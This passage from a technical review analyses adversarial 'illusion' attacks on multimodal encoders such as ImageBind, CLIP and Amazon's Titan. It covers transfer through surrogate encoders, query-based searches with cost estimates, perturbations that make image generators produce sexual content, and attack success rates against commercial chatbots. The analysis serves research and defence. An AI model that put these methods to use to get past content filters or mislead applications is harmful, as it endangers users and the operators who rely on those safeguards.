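Real training does not reach this ideal, as ImageBind's 67% accuracy on photos shows. Still, the similarities in trained encoders are roughly what we would expect from this account. Salvatore and colleagues found that natural images in CLIP score about 0.3 with short prompts that describe them, while white noise scores about 0.25 with the same prompts. At CLIP's temperature, that difference of 0.05 gives the natural image about 150 times the weight of the noise.

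An attacker has a different objective: to raise one similarity as far as possible. The attack adjusts 150,528 values for a single pair, whereas CLIP's training had to find one set of parameters for 400 million pairs. There is no reason to expect the usual similarity of genuine pairs to limit the attack.

Contrastive training may also make encoders easier to attack. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues compared image encoders with the same architecture in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022). On CIFAR-10, attacks with a bound of 1/255 cut accuracy from 95% to 19% after ordinary training with labels, and from 93% to 14% after contrastive training without labels. They attribute the difference to false negatives, which are images of the same class that training treats as mismatches. Pushing these images apart leaves the classes loosely grouped and close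 to one another. Removing likely false negatives closed up to 68% of the difference in robustness.

CLIP's training has a similar weakness, because a batch may contain two dog photos with interchangeable captions. But Gupta and colleagues tested only image and video classification, so a link to cross-modal illusions is still a conjecture.

### Images and texts lie in separate regions

The modality gap is another possible reason for the low similarity of genuine matches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, report these averages for ImageBind:

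| Items compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random text and other texts | 0.219 |
| A random image and other images | 0.292 |
| A random image and texts | 0.014 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |

A photo is barely closer to its own caption than to a random photo, and two unrelated texts are much closer to each other than a text is to an unrelated photo. Similarity scores are therefore only comparable between pairs of the same kind. A score of 0.3 indicates a good match between an image and a text, but two unrelated images can score nearly as high.

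These averages also allow a rough estimate of how much the gap matters. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity within a large group is about the squared length of the group's average embedding. The average similarity between two groups is the dot product of their average embeddings. The squared distance between the average image and the average text is therefore

0.292 + 0.219 − 2 × 0.014 ≈ 0.48

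The modality gap is about 0.7, not far from the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP. A photo and its own caption have an average similarity of 0.311, which gives a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.311, or about 1.38. If all the averages come from the same photos and captions, the gap accounts for about a third of that squared distance. The rest must come from differences that vary from pair to pair, such as details in the photo that the caption omits. If the gap were the only difference, a photo and its caption would have a similarity of about 0.76.

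An attack can cross the gap. Salman and colleagues found that their altered images were closer to the target texts than the texts were to one another, with no overlap between the two sets of similarities. An illusion can therefore end up among the texts, where genuine photos are rare. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) offer indirect support in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*. They used images that carried harmful text meanings and made a chatbot misbehave in 73% of attempts. The rate fell to 25% when they made these images resemble harmless ones in just the dimensions that mainly represent text, but only to 63% when they did the same in the dimensions that mainly represent images.

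The gap may still help an attacker by keeping the similarity of genuine matches low. If genuine photos reach only about 0.31 with their captions, an altered image needs only a slightly higher similarity to outrank them. Zhang, Suya and colleagues conjecture that this is why adversarial hubs, which are perturbed items that lie close to many queries at once, work better across modalities than between images. They did not test this by changing the size of the gap.

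### How training could leave a constant gap

Chowers and colleagues offer a detailed explanation for the gap. They prove two results about a simplified form of training in which the embeddings themselves move.

The first result applies when the images and captions start as two tight clusters that are much further apart than they are wide. Chowers and colleagues found such clusters in CLIP before training, using 50 random initialisations and 5,000 images and texts. The contrastive loss pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from images in general. A caption slightly nearer the images than its neighbours gets a larger share of the weight, so the push exceeds the pull and the caption moves away from the images, while a caption slightly further away moves closer. Each cluster flattens until all its members have almost the same position along the line between the clusters.

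For the second result, let a be the images' position along that line and b the captions' position. The net force on caption i along the line is proportional to

(a − b) − ½(1 + Sᵢ)(a − b)

The first term is the pull and the second is the push. Each image's weights over the captions sum to 1, and Sᵢ is the sum of the weights on caption i across all images. If Sᵢ is exactly 1 for every caption, the two terms cancel and the gap does not change. The same must hold with images and captions exchanged, a condition called double stochasticity. Training then aligns the pairs in all other directions, until the same vector g separates every image from its caption and is perpendicular to the differences among images and among captions.

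These conditions do not always hold. In simulations, the weights were approximately balanced late in training but not in the first steps. The gap closed when the temperature was 1 or higher, far above CLIP's 1/100. It also closed in a simulation that started with completely flat clusters, because the weights were unbalanced at first. That result counts against an earlier proposal that the gap arises when the starting embeddings vary in too few dimensions.

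The proofs and simulations are good evidence that contrastive training can preserve a gap that existed at the start. In several trained models, the gap was also nearly perpendicular to the variation within each modality, as predicted. But a perfectly constant gap would account for the entire distance between a photo and its caption, and ImageBind's gap seems to account for only about a third of it.

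### Would closing the gap stop illusions?

Chowers and colleagues also argue that a smaller gap makes an encoder more robust, meaning that an item is more likely to keep the same nearest neighbour when noise alters the embeddings in the other modality. Suppose an image is compared with two captions, whose embeddings are x₁ and x₂. If w = x₁ − x₂ and y is the image's position measured from the midpoint between the captions, the image is closer to x₁ when w · y is positive. Random noise of variance σ² in each coordinate of the captions' embeddings adds variance 2σ²‖y‖² to this score, if the midpoint stays fixed. Moving the image along the gap towards the captions leaves w · y unchanged, because the gap is perpendicular to w, but shortens y, so the noise has less effect.

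For example, suppose w · y is 0.1 and σ is 0.05. Normally distributed noise changes the nearest caption about 12% of the time if the length of y is 1.2, but only about 6% of the time if the length falls to 0.9.

The proposed remedy needs no retraining. It calculates the gap vector, removes any part that lies along the directions in which the texts vary, and shifts all the text embeddings towards the images by what remains. In tests with random noise, this made several encoders more robust without reducing accuracy. In some models, little of the gap remains after this removal, so Chowers and colleagues also tried a looser version that allows shifts along directions in which the texts vary only slightly. On ImageNet and the captioned photos of MS-COCO, the looser version improved robustness by up to about 10% while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. Closing the gap also helped when they rounded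 the embeddings to save storage and when they reworded the answers in a visual question-answering test.

Nearly all of these experiments altered the embeddings directly. Only the rewording test changed any inputs, and those were all text. Chowers and colleagues tested no adversarial images, so their robustness results provide little evidence about illusions.

The mathematics behind the remedy implies that its strict version can't undo an illusion in classification. It shifts every label by the same vector, perpendicular to the differences between labels, so any given image's squared distance to every label changes by the same amount, even if the image is an illusion. If the false label was closest before the shift, it is still closest afterwards.

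Searching for images with a text query is different, because the remedy would then shift the images. Rankings are guaranteed to stay the same only if all the images lie in the usual image region, and a strong illusion lies outside it. The shift would move genuine photos closer to their captions but move the illusion past its target. Using the ImageBind averages, a shift across the whole gap would reduce the squared distance between a photo and its caption from 1.38 to about 0.90. For an illusion with a similarity of 0.96, the squared distance to its target would rise from 0.08 to roughly 0.56, so the illusion would still rank ahead of a typical genuine match. This estimate combines figures from different datasets and assumes that the illusion's remaining error is unrelated to the direction of the gap. An attacker who knew about the shift could also allow for it when making the illusion.

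## Why does one altered input mislead many different applications?

An adversarial illusion can mislead many applications because they all receive the same embedding and can't check it against the original image or sound. If the embedding is close enough to that of a sentence the attacker chose, each application behaves roughly as if it had received that sentence. Experiments with classification, audio retrieval, image generation and text generation support this for applications that rely on a single encoder. But some applications need a much closer match than others, so an illusion that almost always fools a classifier may have no effect on an image generator.

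### The argument

For an illusion x + δ aimed at a target y, with θ and θ′ as the two encoders and φ as the application, the argument of Zhang and colleagues amounts to this:

if θ(x + δ) ≈ θ′(y), then φ(θ(x + δ)) ≈ φ(θ′(y))

The original photo x does not appear on the right-hand side, and φ can be any application. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which application will process the image. The same image could mislead an application that someone builds later on the same encoder.

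The application doesn't have to accept the target's modality either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility program that takes photos and describes them aloud. An attacker can alter a photo so that its embedding is close to a sentence's, even though the program accepts no text, because only the attacker needs to encode the sentence. The researchers did not test such a program, but PandaGPT, the language model in their experiments, shows that an application may have little information about which modality an embedding came from. Its developers had fine-tuned it only on images paired with text, and it sometimes described a sound as if it were an image.

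*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a similar weakness in multimodal language models. These models often use separately trained encoders and inherit their vulnerabilities. A misleading embedding then passes into the stage that combines the inputs.

The argument assumes that the application gets information about the input only through this embedding, and that its result changes little when the embedding moves slightly. The second assumption depends on how far the embedding moves. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity of 0.09 between an unaltered photo and a random label in ImageBind corresponds to a distance of about 1.35. An illusion with a similarity of 0.96 is still about 0.28 away from its target. Only experiments can show whether that is close enough for a given application to produce the same result as it would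 for the target.

### Generated images

Zhang and colleagues gave the picture generator BindDiffusion the ImageBind embeddings of ImageNet photos before and after an attack at 16/255. An ordinary image classifier that does not use ImageBind then labelled the photos and the generated pictures.

| Picture shown to the classifier | Original label ranked first | Original label in top five | Target label ranked first | Target label in top five |
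|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo | 85% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered photo | 77% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated from unaltered photo | 42% | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Generated from altered photo | 0% | 1% | 64% | 92% |

Pictures generated from illusions matched the false label more often than pictures generated from genuine photos matched the true one (64% against 42%). With about 100 photos, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. One possible reason is that an illusion's target is a short phrase such as "A photo of a dog", which describes only the dog. A real photo's embedding also reflects the background and other objects, which may dominate the generated picture.

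Zhang and colleagues write that in this experiment they used only photos from which BindDiffusion could generate a correctly classified picture, but then the 42% for unaltered photos should have been 100%. The table more likely covers all the photos, including many that BindDiffusion handles badly even without an attack.

The classifier still gave 77% of the altered photos their original label and never chose the target. The drop from 85% may just be an effect of the added noise. The altered photos therefore don't resemble their targets in a way that every image-recognition system would detect. The illusion is specific to the encoder, so an application that uses a different encoder is at risk only if the illusion also works on that one.

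### Generated text and retrieved captions

To test text generation, Zhang and colleagues altered thermal street scenes to match the sentence "A criminal with a gun". They asked PandaGPT what was in each image, then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether the answer described anything unsafe. GPT-4o flagged none of the answers for the unaltered images. For the altered images, it flagged 64% according to the paper's text and 68% according to its table.

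Either figure is far above zero, but the test was narrow. PandaGPT works poorly with ImageBind's thermal embeddings, so the team encoded the thermal images with the encoder for ordinary photos. The result is therefore not evidence about thermal embeddings. All the images also had the same target, and the criterion of "anything unsafe" was loose enough that an answer about a burning car would have counted as a success.

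For audio retrieval, the software had to find the caption closest to each AudioCaps recording.

| Sounds and captions compared | ImageBind: target caption first | ImageBind: target in top five | ImageBind: alignment | AudioCLIP: target caption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct caption | 13% | 32% | 0.21 | not reported |
| Unaltered, random target | 0% | 0% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Altered, 0.005 | 1% | 10% | 0.13 | 90% |
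| Altered, 0.01 | 48% | 68% | 0.33 | 95% |
| Altered, 0.05 | 99% | 100% | 0.86 | 99% |
| Altered, 0.1 | 99% | 100% | 0.93 | 99% |
| Altered, 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 0.96 | 99% |

(In the first row, the "target" is the correct caption.)

The attack almost always succeeded with both encoders at bounds of 0.05 and above. At 0.01 in ImageBind, it succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 67% for the attack on sound classification, although its average alignment was slightly higher. The success rate was possibly lower because detailed captions are more similar to one another than short category labels are, since several captions can mention the same dog or car.

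Retrieval and zero-shot classification both pick the item with the closest embedding, so it is not surprising that an attack on one also works on the other. Generation is a better test of the argument, because a generator has to build its output from the whole embedding.

### How close must the embedding be?

Zhang and colleagues also produced illusions by querying ImageBind without using its parameters. This version reaches lower alignment, so it gives some idea of how much alignment a generator needs. All the illusions below had a bound of 16/255.

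| Input | Alignment with the label | Classification picks the label | Generated picture matches the label | Label in top five for generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo, correct label | 0.29 | 67% | 42% | 64% |
| Illusion from a query attack that stopped early | 0.26 | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| Illusion from a full query attack | 0.37 | 98% | 38% | 58% |
| Illusion from a white-box attack | 0.96 | 100% | 64% | 92% |

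At an alignment of 0.26, the illusions fooled the classifier 98% of the time, but none of the generated pictures had the target as its top label. This is partly because each search stopped once the illusion fooled the classifier. The attack also pushed the photo away from the other labels, which helps the target rank first but gives a generator little information about what to draw.

Genuine photos had an alignment of only 0.29 but produced the right picture 42% of the time, probably because of the rest of the embedding. If an embedding of length 1 has a similarity of c to the target, the part that points along the target makes up c² of its squared length, which is about 7% at 0.26, 8% at 0.29, 14% at 0.37 and 92% at 0.96. In the embedding of a genuine dog photo, much of the remaining 92% describes the particular dog and its surroundings, so it helps the generator draw a dog. In a weak illusion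 made from a photo of a bus, much of the remaining 93% probably still describes the bus. A classifier can ignore that part if no label in its list matches it better than the target does, but a generator uses it.

This also supports Zhang and colleagues' objection, raised against earlier work, that a similarity score alone doesn't prove that an application will go wrong. But the table doesn't give an exact threshold for generation, because it has only three levels of adversarial alignment, and they come from different versions of the attack.

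### Matching a picture instead of a sentence

If a generator works best with embeddings of real pictures, an attacker might do better to imitate a picture. The CrossFire attack in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* imitates a picture that Stable Diffusion generates from the target sentence. For recordings, it imitates a sound from Stable Audio. Zhao and colleagues had already used the same idea for pictures in 2023.

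The CrossFire experiments compared this with direct matching to the sentence, the method of Zhang and colleagues. For photos, the target was always "A huge tiger". BindDiffusion generated a picture from each altered photo, and PandaGPT generated a text. A picture counted as a success if an OpenCLIP model, choosing from a list of ten animals, labelled it a tiger. A text counted if it contained the word "tiger". The ImageNet results were:

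| Bound | Direct matching: pictures | Direct matching: texts | CrossFire: pictures | CrossFire: texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 19% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| 4/255 | 48% | 36% | 76% | 72% |
| 8/255 | 49% | 42% | 93% | 79% |
| 16/255 | 51% | 47% | 98% | 87% |
| 32/255 | 57% | 51% | 99% | 94% |

At 16/255, CrossFire succeeded with 98% of the photos in BindDiffusion and 87% in PandaGPT, so at least 85% must have misled both. This is the most direct evidence that a single altered file can mislead two quite different applications.

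Direct matching misled BindDiffusion only 51% of the time at 16/255, even though the altered photos' alignment with the sentence had reached 0.93. CrossFire's alignment was 0.97, but the two figures are not comparable. The unaltered photos scored 0.03 under direct matching and 0.42 under CrossFire, so the first method's figures must measure similarity to the sentence and the second's similarity to the generated picture.

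The paper attributes CrossFire's advantage to the modality gap. In its ImageBind example, a real photo of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to the generated tiger picture but only 0.29 to the sentence "A huge tiger". If the remaining errors of the two attacks are unrelated to the real photo, a CrossFire illusion should have a similarity of about 0.97 × 0.67, or 0.65, to it. For an illusion made by direct matching, the similarity would be about 0.93 × 0.29, or 0.27. BindDiffusion's core generator takes image embeddings as input, so it would plausibly respond better to the CrossFire illusion.

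The results for sounds don't fit this explanation as well. Direct matching moves both photos and sounds towards the embedding of a sentence, so a generator that handles text embeddings poorly should do about equally badly on both. But at the largest bounds tested, direct matching misled BindDiffusion with 57% of ImageNet photos and 87% of AudioCaps sounds, at similar alignment (0.96 and 0.94). CrossFire misled it with 97% of those sounds, although it moved them towards the embedding of another sound, which presumably also lies outside the region for images. The modality gap may therefore explain part of CrossFire's advantage, but some of it must have another cause.

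The choice of target sentence could be that cause. The photos all had the target "A huge tiger" and the sounds all had "A tiger is barking", so BindDiffusion may respond badly to the first sentence. Giving it each sentence's embedding directly, without an attack, would test this, but neither paper reports doing so.

The main weakness of the CrossFire experiments is that they tested only one target sentence per medium. They used 100 files from each of six datasets and repeated every run ten times, so the results are unlikely to depend on which files were chosen, but they could depend heavily on the target. Zhang and colleagues used only about 100 photos but assigned their targets at random. They also used a standard classifier, which normally chooses among 1,000 categories, instead of a list of ten animals. Direct matching should have done better on the easier CrossFire test, yet it succeeded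 51% of the time there, compared with 64% in Zhang and colleagues' test. CrossFire's advantage over direct matching is probably real, but the gap between its 98% success rate and direct matching's 51% may not be typical of other targets.

Success rates were much lower for a second target, "A dog is playing ball", which required the generated output to show or mention both the dog and the ball. At 16/255, CrossFire succeeded with 56% of pictures and 14% of texts, compared with 26% and 4% for direct matching. Both attacks had an alignment of at least 0.94, so high alignment evidently doesn't guarantee that every detail of the target will appear in the output. Without results for genuine photos of dogs playing ball, it is hard to tell whether the attack failed to convey the ball or the generators would have left it out anyway.

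Imitating a picture can also produce a weaker match to the target text. When Zhao and colleagues altered photos to match generated pictures, the photos reached a similarity of only 0.30 to the target sentence in one version of CLIP, compared with 0.57 when they were matched to the sentence directly. The generated pictures themselves scored about 0.30, so this kind of illusion has little advantage over a genuine picture when an application chooses among labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report that targets from the input's own modality work poorly when the application compares images with text. Either kind of illusion can affect several applications, but an attacker who knows whether the application compares or generates can choose the more effective one.

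### Newer generators

BindDiffusion and PandaGPT both date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues describe many of BindDiffusion's pictures as poor even without an attack, so it is unclear how many attacks failed because of the generator. The researchers expected better generators to make the attack more effective.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) partially tested this in *Mind the Trojan Horse* by attacking image generators equipped with an IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets users supply a picture as a prompt alongside text. They altered 20 paintings by up to 8/255 so that the generators would produce sexual content, and combined each painting with 50 harmless text prompts. Their main attack matched the paintings to an explicit picture. For comparison, they also matched them to the word "Nudity", as Zhang and colleagues would have done. The table shows how often a content filter flagged the output of two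 generators when the picture prompt had its full weight.

| Picture prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered painting | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Painting matched to the word | 93.5% | 38.1% |
| Painting matched to the explicit picture | 95.3% | 85.1% |
| The explicit picture itself | 100% | 95.6% |

Matching a picture again worked better than matching text, but the difference was tiny for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and large for SDXL. The difference was clearer for both models with a detector for exposed body parts, at 81% against 56% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 54% against 22% for SDXL. Chen and colleagues observed that direct matching tended to produce abstract, badly formed figures, which this detector often misses.

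SDXL is the newer of the two generators and follows the explicit picture almost as faithfully as the other, but it was much less vulnerable to direct matching. A better generator therefore doesn't necessarily make this form of the attack more effective. The two systems also used different image encoders, so the generator may not explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues' expectation holds up better for attacks that match a picture. The T2I-Adapter, another add-on for picture prompts, was too weak to reproduce the explicit picture reliably. The filter flagged only 12% of the adapter's output when the adapter received that picture and 11% when it received an altered painting. The attack still changed the adapter's output, whose similarity to the original painting fell from 0.74 to about 0.52. Stable Diffusion unCLIP, which has the same architecture as BindDiffusion, produced flagged output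 for 56% of explicit prompts and 60% of altered ones. In both cases, the generator seems to have been the main limit on the attack's success.

There is still little evidence on newer systems. Even this 2025 study tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and SDXL, released in 2023. It also used a single explicit picture as the target for all the paintings, a weakness shared by the CrossFire experiments.

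### Applications that use more than one embedding

Many newer applications don't get all their information about an input from one shared embedding. For example, an image generator with an IP-Adapter also receives the user's text, and a weight controls how much the picture influences the output. Chen and colleagues tested paintings altered to match an explicit picture's embedding. When they lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of outputs flagged fell from 95% to 22% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 85% to 2% in SDXL. The explicit picture itself had almost as little effect at that weight, so the text limited the influence of any picture, altered or not.

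Some IP-Adapters read an earlier layer of the encoder instead of the shared embedding. That layer has a separate vector for each part of the image. Direct matching can't be applied there because the text encoder produces nothing of the same form, but matching a picture is still possible. At full weight, the filter flagged 77% to 96% of the output from three generators with such adapters, including the 2024 generator Kolors.

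An application can be misled even when it has a second source of information about the same image. Chen and colleagues also tested a virtual try-on program, which shows a person wearing a garment from a photo. The program processes the garment photo through an additional network that the attack did not target, but the filter still flagged 83% of its output for altered photos, compared with 5% for unaltered ones. *SoundBreak* (2026) found that changing only the sound could make models that process sound, video and text together give wrong answers. Those attacks were untargeted, so they do not show that an attacker could choose the answer.

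An application that uses two encoders can resist an attack on one of them if the other controls the feature that the attacker wants to change. In a face-swapping test, one version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 used a face-recognition network for identity and CLIP for the structure of the face. Unaltered photos scored 0.04 for identity similarity, and photos of the target face scored 0.47. Attacking the face-recognition network raised the score to 0.37, but attacking CLIP raised it only to 0.06. Chen and colleagues set the program to rely mainly on the face-recognition network, so the protection might be weaker with other settings.

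Developers may also retrain an encoder for their own application, which makes it somewhat different from the one the attacker studied. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) examined versions of CLIP adapted for tasks such as locating objects in an image or tracing their outlines. Adversarial images made using these versions had only limited success against the original CLIP.

Language models that take images often combine a CLIP-type encoder with further training, and a general attack on such encoders affects them unevenly. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single untargeted perturbation of up to 12/255 that an attacker can add to any photo. On average, it reduced the zero-shot classification accuracy of nine CLIP-type encoders by 76% of its original value. In four language models, it reduced scores for captioning and answering questions about images by between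 4% and 67%. These models use different encoders and perform different tasks, so the experiment can't show which difference weakened the attack.

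## How far does the attack work without access to the encoder?

An attacker who can't see an encoder's parameters can often still mislead it, but needs larger perturbations or many more attempts than in a white-box attack. In the original experiments, illusions made on one encoder nearly always worked on closely related encoders and almost never on encoders of a different design. Repeated queries fooled two open encoders at least 98% of the time and Amazon's commercial encoder, Titan, 30% of the time. Later attacks that use several surrogate encoders work on a much wider range of models. In 2026, images made with three free CLIP encoders led ten commercial language models to describe the attacker's chosen scene in 77% of tests on average, although the criterion for success was fairly loose.

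### Why several surrogates help

A perturbation computed on one surrogate exploits whatever raises the similarity there, including quirks that no other encoder shares. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the white-box objective over K surrogates:

L(δ) = (1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(θₖ(x + δ), θₖ′(y))]

Here θₖ is the k-th surrogate's encoder for the input and θₖ′ is its encoder for the target. Each surrogate produces its own embedding of the target, so the surrogates' embedding spaces can differ completely, even in their number of dimensions.

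A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the gradient of each of four surrogates is the sum of a part that all encoders share and a part specific to that surrogate, both of length 1. Averaging the gradients leaves the shared part at length 1, but the specific parts point in unrelated directions, so their average has length 1/√4, or 0.5. The perturbation then depends more on patterns that an unseen encoder probably also uses. If the encoders share nothing, the attack only finds an image that works on each surrogate separately, and it does not transfer.

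An average can also hide a failure, since similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two similarities of 0.5. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), which describes an attack on the long-term memory of AI agents, notes that one surrogate can dominate the gradient of a plain average. At every step, its attack shifts weight toward surrogates on which progress has stalled.

### Transfer between relatives of CLIP

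Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on photos, using a bound of 16/255 and 300 steps. Each of their four encoders is either a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, or a ResNet, which slides small filters across the image. The table shows how often the target label ranked first.

| Illusions made on | ImageBind (ViT) | OpenCLIP-ViT | AudioCLIP (ResNet) | OpenCLIP-ResNet |
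|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP-ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Illusions made on a single surrogate encoder succeeded 88% to 100% of the time against encoders with the same architecture, but at most 1% of the time against encoders with a different one. Illusions made on both OpenCLIP encoders together worked on all four encoders, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that joint optimisation can make illusions transfer between architectures.

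The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Two of the four targets were the surrogates themselves, so the attacker had full access to them. On the other two, the pair did hardly better than the matching surrogate alone (100% and 90%, compared with 100% and 88%). The experiment doesn't show that two surrogates help against a third kind of encoder, because it didn't test one.

One image can come close to its target in two unrelated embedding spaces at once. This is plausible because the attacker can adjust more than 70 image values for every number in the two embeddings, even with about a thousand numbers in each.

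The successes within each design also come from encoders with a common origin. ImageBind uses OpenCLIP's image and text encoders unchanged, so if the surrogate was the same version of OpenCLIP, the attacker effectively had ImageBind's own parameters for photos and labels. Zhang and colleagues say only that the surrogate was a ViT version of OpenCLIP, so it may have been a different version from ImageBind's.

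AudioCLIP's developers started from a ResNet version of CLIP and trained it further. Illusions did not transfer to the finished AudioCLIP, only to a partly trained checkpoint that the developers had released for compatibility with CLIP. The table shows the results for that checkpoint. The finished model has the same architecture as the checkpoint and started from the same CLIP model, so further training alone was enough to stop the transfer.

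### Searching with queries alone

Zhang and colleagues adapted the Square attack, an existing method that needs no gradients, for attackers without a surrogate. The attack makes a random change to a square region of the image, queries the encoder for the new embedding, and keeps the change only if a score improves. Most changes don't help, so the search takes thousands of queries.

The score rises when the image's embedding moves closer to the target and falls when it moves closer to other labels. The printed equation has the opposite sign on the part for other labels, which would reward closeness to them, but this contradicts the paper's text and is probably a misprint. This attack depends more on the application than the white-box version does, because the attacker has to know or guess the other labels.

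The researchers allowed up to 100,000 queries per image and normally stopped once the illusion fooled the classifier. All the illusions had a bound of 16/255.

| Target and method | Alignment of genuine pairs | Alignment of illusions | Target label first | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, queries | 0.29 | 0.26 | 98% | 18,942 |
| AudioCLIP, queries | 0.14 | 0.17 | 100% | 4,112 |
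| Titan, queries | 0.47 | 0.40 | 30% | 20,919 |
| Titan, hybrid | 0.47 | 0.42 | 42% | 18,019 |

ImageBind and AudioCLIP are open models, but this attack worked without using their internals. It fooled their classifiers about as often as the white-box attack did. However, its low alignment gives an attacker much less control over image generators (see the previous section).

Attacking AudioCLIP took less than a quarter as many queries as attacking ImageBind. One likely reason is that AudioCLIP separates labels less clearly. It ranked the correct label first for only 27% of unaltered photos, so a small change in the embedding is more likely to put a different label on top.

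### The attack on Amazon's Titan

Titan is a stricter test because Amazon has not published its design or parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as the first adversarial alignment attack on this commercial encoder. Illusions built using only surrogate encoders succeeded 3% of the time, and those built using only queries to Titan succeeded 30% of the time. The hybrid attack, which started the query search from the surrogate illusions instead of the unaltered photos, succeeded 42% of the time.

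The hybrid attack can benefit from illusions that fail to transfer. An illusion that doesn't change Titan's label may still have moved part of the way towards the target, which gives the random search a better starting point. The slightly lower number of queries fits this explanation.

However, the Titan tests used only 50 images, so the two rates correspond to 15 and 21 successes. A difference of six images could easily be chance, and the hybrid attack's true success rate could be from about 29% to 56%. The 3% for direct transfer must come from a different sample, because any success rate on 50 images is a multiple of 2%.

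Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the hybrid attack also works on unrelated embedding spaces. The low rate of direct transfer fits the second explanation better. It doesn't rule out the first, because illusions stopped transferring to AudioCLIP after further training, even though AudioCLIP is based on CLIP.

At Amazon's price of $0.00006 per image query, 20,919 queries cost about $1.26, and the hybrid attack's 18,019 queries cost about $1.08. These averages probably understate the cost of a successful illusion. If the 70% of searches that failed had all run to the limit of 100,000 queries and been counted, the average would be at least 70,000. Either the published averages leave out the failures, or the researchers ended those searches early.

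If the failures ran to the limit, each cost $6. Counting failures, a successful illusion would have cost about $15 with queries alone and about $9 with the hybrid attack. If the averages instead include failures that ended early, the figures are about $4 and $2.60. Either way, Titan's price would not stop a determined attacker. Google charged $0.0025 per image for its embedding service at the time, so 20,919 queries there would have cost about $52.

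Another obstacle, besides price, is that a provider may notice thousands of nearly identical images from one customer. Huang and colleagues argue that transfer attacks are more practical partly because they avoid such suspicious traffic.

### One perturbation for many images and encoders

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every photo. X-Transfer, by Huang and colleagues, computes a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any photo. It uses up to 64 CLIP-type encoders as surrogates. Computing gradients for all of them at every step would take a lot of computation, so each step uses only a few. X-Transfer favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least, along with some that it has rarely tried.

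The untargeted version worked better with more surrogates when tested on nine encoders that were not among them. The perturbation removed 48% of these encoders' classification accuracy with one surrogate, 69% with 16, 74% with 32 and 76% with 64. Using one of the 16 surrogates at each step worked about as well as using all of them and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. The number of surrogates mattered more than the rule for choosing them, since choosing at random from the set of 16 still removed 67% of the accuracy.

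A targeted version is closer to an adversarial illusion because it moves every photo towards the same chosen text. Huang and colleagues tested ten such texts, adding each one to every dataset's usual labels and counting how often it ranked first. With 64 surrogates, the target ranked first in 80% of cases on average across the nine unseen encoders and eight datasets. The rate was 100% for the small pictures of CIFAR-10 but 57% for ImageNet, where the target has to outrank 1,000 ordinary labels.

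Search was harder to manipulate. When the target text was the search query, the altered image ranked about 168th on average among 3,900 images. With that average, it would rarely appear on the first page of results, although some altered images may have ranked much higher.

The attack did not use any of the nine test encoders, but some were similar to the surrogates. For example, one was a large encoder trained on the MetaCLIP dataset, and the surrogates included smaller encoders trained on the same data. The experiment is good evidence that the attack transfers among CLIP-type encoders, including those with different sizes and training sets. It provides less evidence about encoders trained in other ways.

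The targeted perturbations also disrupted four open language models that accept images, but their control over the wording of the answers was weak. On one standard set of photos, Huang and colleagues measured scores between 11 and 18 on BLEU-4, a measure of shared word sequences on which an identical text scores 100. These scores only weakly support their claim that the answers closely matched the target text.

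### Commercial language models

A commercial language model is harder to attack than Titan in one respect, because its users see only text answers, not embeddings. Recent attacks therefore do all their optimisation on surrogate models. The attacker alters a photo to bring its embedding closer to that of a target image, and sometimes also to those of the image's captions, then submits the altered photo to the commercial model.

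Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, testing seven attacks on ten recent commercial models and 14 other widely used ones. Their own method, O-Attack, used three CLIP ViT encoders as surrogates and made no queries during the attack. The table shows success rates at a bound of 16/255 for O-Attack and two earlier methods, M-Attack and MPCAttack. M-Attack used the same three surrogates, while MPCAttack added two encoders trained in other ways.

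| Commercial model | M-Attack | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 44% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 77% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38% | 78% | 81% |
| Grok | 38% | 66% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 41% | 78% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| MiniMax M3 | 24% | 46% | 65% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52% | 82% | 85% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31% | 54% | 62% |
| Step 3.7 | 17% | 47% | 71% |
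| Average | 36% | 65% | 77% |

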